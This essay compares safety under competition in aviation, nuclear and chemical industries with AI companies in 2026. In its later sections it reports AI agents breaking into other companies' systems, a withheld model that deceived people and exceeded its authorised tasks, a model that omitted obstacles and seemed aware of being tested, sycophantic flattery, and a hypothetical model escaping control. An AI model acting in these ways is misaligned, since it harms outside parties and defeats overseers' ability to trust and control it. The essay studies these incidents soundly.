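Rose could not tell which of several explanations was right. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance. One close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a disaster, like the judgment-proof firms in Shavell's model. Low profits also mean a small reputation premium, which makes cheating more attractive in Klein and Leffler's model. Large airlines' safety may have been steadier because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety, watched them more closely. Under any of these explanations, competition is most dangerous when it pushes weak companies close to failure and nobody is inspecting them.

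### What happened after deregulation

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board set American air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then phased out these controls, and new airlines entered the market. A Cato Institute article explains why people feared that safety would suffer. If airlines had been exceeding the FAA's safety requirements while their fares were protected, price competition might force them to do less.

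In one of Rose's models, the airline accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year between 1957 and 1986, enough to halve it every ten years. When she let the rate vary from year to year, she found no increase in risk after deregulation. By the early 1980s, the airlines in her sample had about three accidents for every million departures, and most of those accidents killed nobody.

Markets deserve only limited credit for this. The rate had been falling for two decades before airlines could compete on price, as jets replaced propeller planes and air traffic control improved. The FAA also kept its rules on aircraft design, maintenance and crews. Deregulation therefore shows that companies can compete hard on price without more accidents when the law sets a minimum level of safety. It doesn't show what they would have done without that minimum, which is closer to the situation that pessimists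 about AI have in mind. Rose warned that her findings on profits are not an argument for or against deregulation.

Cheaper fares also led some people to fly instead of drive. Driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying, so price competition probably saved lives on the roads, whatever its effect on aircraft safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers compete under the same regulator as airlines, but a design fault can put hundreds of planes at risk at once. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737 instead. This plane, the 737 MAX, would reach customers sooner than a new design, and pilots who already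 flew the 737 would need little retraining.

The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing corrected for this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

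The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and weak oversight by the FAA. The investigation uncovered pressure of several kinds:

- **Schedule.** Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the deadlines.
- **Pilot training.** Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed training in a simulator before moving to the MAX. Boeing also got references to MCAS removed from the pilots' manual.
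- **Delegated certification.** The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of these employees said they perceived undue pressure.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

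Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But Indonesia's official investigation of the Lion Air crash also faulted the design of MCAS. It found mistakes by others too, including the poor calibration of a replacement sensor. The day before the crash, the same plane had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit showed the crew how to switch off the system's power. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know.

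The failures cost Boeing far more than earlier crashes had cost manufacturers. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) mentions billions of dollars in losses, and by January 2020 Boeing expected the total to exceed $18 billion. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, and most of the settlement went to airlines as compensation.

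### Why the expected loss did not prevent the crashes

A penalty deters people only if they believe the danger is real. Suppose that simulator training would have prevented a disaster costing Boeing $20 billion. The training would have cost Boeing $150 million in discounts on Southwest's first order of 150 planes alone. At those figures, it was worth paying for only if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. A manager who believed that pilots would correct the fault in four seconds would have estimated a far smaller reduction. For the same reason, Askell and her co-authors expected overconfident AI companies to spend too little on safety.

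Even the first crash did not correct this. Soon afterwards, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The people who made the decisions also had different incentives from the company. Delays and discounts would have counted against them immediately, whereas a crash might never happen or happen after they had moved on. By the time of the first crash, the MAX's chief engineer and its general manager had both taken other jobs at Boeing.

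Competition gave airlines savings on fuel and training that they wanted and could estimate, but neither they nor their passengers could see what MCAS might do. After the crashes, an airline that wanted to leave Boeing had one alternative for large jets, Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. Klein and Leffler's argument depends on the threat that customers will leave, and that threat is weaker in such a market. Rivalry made shortcuts tempting but not inevitable, since Airbus was under similar pressure from Boeing and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo.

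The Boeing 737 MAX also complicates the lesson of deregulation. The law set minimum safety standards for aircraft, but the FAA relied on Boeing's staff to tell it whether the plane met them. Boeing and the FAA both later suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The House committee concluded from two crashes of a compliant model in under five months that the rules themselves needed repair.

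### Nuclear operators inspect one another

An industry can also try to restrain its own members. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened every American nuclear operator, because the public might turn against all of them for one company's mistake. They responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes INPO as a form of self-regulation through peer review, with authority to press individual members for change.

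INPO's teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. They watch a plant's operators at work, compare what they see with standards the industry helped write, and give the plant a numerical grade. The company's chief executive hears the criticism in person. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which helps staff speak frankly but prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

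World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a plant's grade affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer, and that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them. INPO can also take its complaints to a company's board. Jack Devanney, who is much more critical of the government's inspectors, argues that an American plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. He adds that the industry's shared pool for large accidents gave operators a financial reason to watch one another.

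Peer pressure was not always enough. According to slides published by CSIS, a think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, but saw no lasting improvement. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's leaders left.

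*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chair Ho Nieh describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A 1998 analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO's Jeff Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so operators recoup part of their safety spending by avoiding shutdowns.

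The United States has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit to the operators' own staff. There have also been narrow escapes, such as in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the danger for years.

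Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Several of the others said they might join, and some of their reactors are still only designs. But the NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which new companies may not share.

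### Chemical companies inspect themselves

American chemical companies had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

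The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. It did not require companies to cut pollution by a set amount. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress and submitted results signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

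King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and 130 to 160 of those companies were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

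Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference was about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. In a separate comparison of the periods before and after the launch, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2.

King and Lenox suspect that membership relieved polluters of some outside pressure to change, because they could point to the programme as evidence of good intentions. They are cautious about this explanation, since the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each company. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. The results are stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress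 than that it slowed their progress.

Two later studies with data up to 2001 found that the programme increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

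The size of the effect on accidents is uncertain. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affected whether a company joined but did not otherwise affect its accidents. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

If both findings are right, self-interest could explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company gains from learning how to prevent one. Pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary programme that spreads good advice would then reduce explosions much more than pollution.

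From 2005, the association required members to get certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. A certificate can confirm that a company has the required procedures without showing that they reduce harm.

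### What AI companies have and lack

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's work leads to the conclusion that effective programmes have an outside power to discipline members and an impartial way to check on them. INPO had both. The table compares the two industries with AI on these and three other conditions:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | AI companies in late 2026 |
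|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Few members | Yes, and every operator belongs | No, and most companies stayed outside | A few leaders, but many other developers |
| Real inspection | Visits by experienced teams | Self-assessment | Invited evaluators at some companies |
| Power to punish | Pressure on boards, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Expulsion, never used | Mostly bad publicity |
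| A state able to step in | Can close a plant | Enforced pollution laws but not the codes | Limited, and different in each country |

A disaster caused by one AI company could bring strict laws or public anger on all of them, which gives them some reason to watch one another. But competitors could also gain from the disaster, because customers can switch to them. People who feared nuclear power after Three Mile Island could not choose a safer reactor in the same way, so nuclear operators had little to gain from another operator's accident.

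The small number of leading AI companies should make agreement easier, as it did for nuclear operators. Having few leaders helps less when the danger depends on the company with the weakest safeguards, because companies outside the leading group also release capable models, some of them open-weight. INPO, the nuclear operators' safety body, could cover the whole industry because nobody can run a reactor without a licence, a site and insurance.

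Embedded evaluators make self-policing in AI more like the nuclear industry's under INPO than the chemical industry's under the early Responsible Care programme. But AI companies are not graded on a common scale, as nuclear plants are by INPO, so chief executives can't see from a grade when a competitor is doing better. AI companies' own safety pledges are more like the Responsible Care codes, because each company largely decides what it has promised and whether it has kept its word.

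The largest gap is in punishment. An evaluator that finds a serious danger can publish a warning, but it can't raise the company's insurance premium or get the model withdrawn. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts how far rivals can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement, so the companies may not be free to fill this gap themselves. This legal limit is one reason Amodei wants government support for coordination.

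No American agency licenses advanced AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to fine developers and restrict a model's sale, but only within the European market. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the presidential commission considered a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

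AI companies also compete more directly than nuclear operators did when they founded INPO. At the time, most operators sold electricity at regulated prices in their own regions, so one could teach another how to run a plant without losing customers. An AI company that shares its methods may help a competitor overtake it.

Established self-policing can survive competition. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. By the time of the sales, the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had been inspecting plants for about twenty years, and the new owners lost money whenever a reactor shut down.

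## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies have no common inspection body like the nuclear operators' INPO, so each company has written most of its safety commitments itself. The main ones are in documents called safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so with competitors in mind.

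### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that a company adds little risk when a competitor has already exposed the world to the same danger.

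This reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a criminal can already get help with a biological weapon from one careless company's model, a second careless model makes little difference. But suppose each carelessly run model has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. One such model then creates a 10 percent risk and two create a 19 percent risk, so the second company's safeguards prevent nearly as much risk as the first's.

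Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 of its policy removed a commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy instead has non-binding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, adds that Anthropic would still hold back dangerous AI, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. Likewise, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race could be only as cautious as its lead allowed.

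The revision had some benefit for safety. The risk reports gave METR something specific to examine, and outsiders learned more from METR's criticisms than they would have from a promise to pause, although a report can't stop a company from going ahead.

Companies have also hurried their tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess its latest models, after allowing months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. The New York Times later obtained company emails about a more serious case. It reported that OpenAI executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'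 safety commitments*. Staff had raised concerns about the models' hacking abilities months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

None of this proves that competition caused companies to rush, because a monopolist with impatient investors might rush too. In practice, pressure from rivals and pressure from investors are hard to separate. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and points out that the leading developers must outpace competitors to earn that money back.

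### What Anthropic tells investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic used to risk little by warning about AI, because the warnings set it apart from its competitors, whereas a company can be liable for what it tells investors. Lawyers also list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the warnings there are better evidence of what Anthropic considers possible than of what it expects.

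*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes two passages about competitors from the prospectus. In the first, Anthropic warns that the regulation it campaigns for could "slow our growth relative to competitors". In the second, it says that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinising it more closely than "less transparent competitors". The second warning is a problem for the optimists, whose argument depends on buyers finding out about failures quickly. If reporting accidents attracts investigators and staying silent does not, companies have a reason to stay silent.

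Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of this kind of work. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic believes that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else, which is how the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reason.

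Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic as a researcher in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later resigned, described the same pressure from inside. According to The State of AI, he said the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Anthropic's outside shareholders will have unusually little power to make it hurry. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will elect most of the board, and the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This structure protects a decision to forgo profit from shareholder pressure, but the company could still lose customers to a competitor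 with a better model. Outside shareholders also couldn't make the founders act cautiously if the founders no longer wanted to.

### Models that companies held back

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In an early example, Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following year. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first, though an earlier launch might not have matched ChatGPT's success.

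OpenAI made a comparable choice in September 2026, when competition was much fiercer. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it would not do so because its own tests had found safety risks, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

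The decision cost OpenAI whatever it had spent on work for the model that it could not reuse. OpenAI also went perhaps a month or two without a new flagship, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. In Gan's model, falling a month behind would lower a laboratory's chance of commercial leadership by less than two percentage points.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety tests. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Another incident would also have been far more damaging than usual, because OpenAI had just apologised for its agents' intrusions into Australian government websites and had admitted the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

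The replacement only partly improved on the model already on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes the good results harder to trust. OpenAI seems to have refused to release a model clearly worse than its predecessor, which is a lower standard than requiring each new model to be safer.

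OpenAI also postponed its sale of shares. Sam Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The delay may have cost OpenAI little, because it was reportedly then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A cheaper form of restraint is to sell a dangerous model only to selected customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic released one model in two forms in November 2026. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic loses some sales because it turns away or annoys some researchers, but it still earns money from everyone else. Restricted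 release is therefore easier to sustain under competition than delay, but it doesn't address dangers that arise inside the company before release.

### Does Anthropic's growth show that safety sells?

Anthropic is known for caution, and its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. It rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its models also became much better at programming and other paid work during that year, so the growth alone can't show what customers were paying for.

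In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company, which provided a rough test of how much customers care about such incidents. If they cared a great deal, many should have moved to Anthropic. Instead, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter, or $6.8 billion, to about 47 percent in the third, or roughly $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and mainly blames the quality of its models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and a possible seasonal dip.

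This is weak evidence that quality mattered more to customers than safety. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models that July, so customers may have seen little difference in safety between the two companies. Many businesses also sign year-long contracts, so they could not have left immediately.

Researchers could make a better comparison using purchasing records. They could collect contracts for which a business had tested two suppliers' models on its own work and found them about equal in quality and price. If safety made no difference to buyers, the supplier with the better safety record should win about half of these contracts, and the chance of its winning 120 or more out of 200 would be about 0.3%. To find out whether buyers favour suppliers whose models do less harm to outsiders, the researchers would have to measure safety by that harm alone, excluding qualities such as reliability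 that benefit the buyer.

Growth also differs from the reputation premium in Klein and Leffler's model, which is extra profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Neither figure measures how much more customers pay because they trust the company.

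Human Resources Director cites a 2026 survey by the law firm Littler Mendelson of more than 300 American executives, in-house lawyers and personnel managers. Only 45 percent of employers had procedures for checking outside AI suppliers, and 55 percent had a formal process for approving AI tools. More than half of these employers would therefore have had no routine way to reward the safer supplier. Some large companies do want common standards. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 companies contributed to AIUC's standard for AI agents.

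### When users stayed

Consumers have had several chances to punish AI companies for safety failures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it, and withdrew it within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The restored model was not the faulty April version, but OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as less inclined to flatter, so these customers preferred the model that was less safe in that respect.

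The attack on Hugging Face had no visible effect on the number of people using OpenAI's products, which the company put at 1.2 billion a week in September 2026. Growth elsewhere could hide a modest loss of users. The attack also harmed another company, and most people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework had no personal reason to leave.

Harm to outsiders was even clearer in early January 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real women without their consent. The company at first limited image generation on its social network X to paying subscribers, which in effect made a dangerous feature a paid one. Governments, rather than customers, acted for the women. xAI blocked such edits of real people only after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations.

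### A customer that objected to safeguards

The American government has both regulated AI companies and bought from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because lawful purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

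Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label in a separate ruling, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the label could cost the company much more. Anthropic warns investors that other customers may delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also fears selective investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic nevertheless expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

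In this case the buyer wanted fewer safeguards than the seller did, and the safeguards mostly protected people outside the deal. Whether Anthropic was right is partly a political question, since supporters of the Pentagon's position can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Either way, a seller that limits what a powerful customer may do can lose that customer to a competitor. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and said that its agreement respected similar principles on surveillance and weapons.

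Some consumers took Anthropic's side. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026) reports that the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, while downloads of Claude jumped. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. This is some of the best evidence that people will change products on principle, though many may also have feared being watched themselves. They gave up very little by switching, because Claude was free and about as good, so this is weaker evidence that they would have paid more or accepted a worse model.

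Within one month, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but kept its limits on military use. If it had paused, it would have fallen behind every competitor at once, whereas by refusing the Pentagon it lost one large customer and gained some smaller ones.

### Agreements and proposed laws

Companies that won't slow down alone can try to act together. Three attempts in the autumn of 2026 differed in how much they asked:

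| Step | Who supports it | What companies would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Monitor their models, give a team the job of checking the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work | Who the auditors are and what happens if a company breaks its word |
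| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
| Amodei's proposed principles, November | Anthropic | Obey laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, self-improving AI and the pace of development | Whether any legislature will adopt them |

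The Accord is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher notes that the companies that signed already followed several of its practices, so it may have changed little for them. It could still help a safety team by giving them a public promise to cite when a manager wants to skip a test.

Critics told Al Jazeera that the Accord lacks independence, because the companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors. Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors. According to *Human Resources Director*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that the Accord is better than an international agreement, which he does not expect to happen. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei called the Accord a start.

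The Paris Call has a wider range of signatories, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Its shared alerts could still be useful, because a company that learns how a competitor's model escaped from a test can check its own systems for the same weakness, as airlines do after a crash.

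Neither agreement limits how fast companies develop AI. Amodei's proposal does, and he says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A law requiring every company to run a safety test would prevent competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping it, which a lone company can't do.

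Such a law was unlikely to pass in the United States. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Duball reports that Congress was deadlocked. Anthropic has also been promoting a narrower bill, according to a Politico report that Lansing cites. It would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. That would cover a model that could help build a weapon, but not AI-written fraud, whose harm is slower and more scattered.

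### Safety pact or cartel?

Competition law is an obstacle to any private agreement between AI companies to slow down. The law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less because they usually raise prices, and American courts do not accept safety as a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not overrule it.

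Rivals have also cooperated to hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies knew how to remove more pollution than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. Tsoy's competing travel agencies would have profited from the same kind of deal.

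Supporters of pacing can reply that companies can cooperate without privately agreeing on speed. Competitors generally have more freedom to share information about accidents or agree on how to test a model, because neither restricts what they sell. They can also ask the government to set the pace, as Amodei's proposals do. American law protects such joint requests. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken competition law by campaigning together for laws that would harm lorry companies.

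That ruling protects lobbying even when its purpose is to hurt a competitor, and many people suspect Anthropic of this. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would favour itself. Lansing argues that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation, and points out that it opposed SB 1047, a strict Californian bill, in 2024 but endorsed the much weaker SB 53 a year later. Lansing's account omits that Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after legislators made many of them, told the governor, who later vetoed the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

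The economic worry is reasonable even if Anthropic is sincere. A $20 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.03 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would cost a company with $100 million in sales 20 percent. Legislators can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But an exemption leaves a gap wherever safety depends on the weakest participant, because a small developer may also be able to release a dangerous model. Basing the rules on what a model can do would close that gap but burden some small companies.

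Limits on speed could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when they took effect. Anthropic can answer that a limit on self-improving AI would restrict its central business plan, and it warns investors in its prospectus that the measures it supports could slow its growth. But a leader might accept slower growth if the law stopped others from catching up. Critics could judge Anthropic's proposals partly by whether they let a slower competitor catch up before the limits apply to it.

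## What decentralised AI networks would have to show

If legal limits protected today's leading companies, a network without an owner would be more attractive, but its supporters would still have to show that it makes AI safer. Six tests would help settle whether it does. Most of the evidence so far comes from Bittensor, the AI network whose token has the highest total market value.

Nobody has set an official standard for these networks, so the pass marks proposed here are judgements. How much each test matters depends on what the network does. An AI company that buys a list of faults from a network can check the list and fix its own model, so it mainly needs reliable scores and a supplier that will still exist next year. A network that runs models or agents for the public should pass all six tests.

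### Test 1: Do the scores track real safety?

Participants in a network learn to earn high scores, whether or not their work makes anyone safer. On Bittensor, a validator can skip the testing and copy other validators' scores, which pays well because Yuma Consensus rewards agreement. Validators can also collude to favour certain miners, and miners can prepare for tests they have seen before. Bittensor lets subnet owners hide new scores for a while so that validators can copy only old ones, but old scores work nearly as well if the ranking of miners seldom changes.

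An outside examiner could test a subnet by secretly adding 200 submissions with known answers to its ordinary work. Half would report real faults, and the rest would be convincing but worthless. When one of each is picked at random, the real fault should score higher at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guesswork. The figure should stay above 85 percent when validators with 30 percent of the stake collude. The examiner would need new submissions for each test but could publish the old ones, which would preserve much of the openness that advocates value.

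*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the largest study of who gets paid on Bittensor. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI platform. They collected daily records for 121,567 wallets, the accounts that hold tokens, in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Miners' pay correlated with their stake at 0.5 to 0.8 but with their performance at only 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

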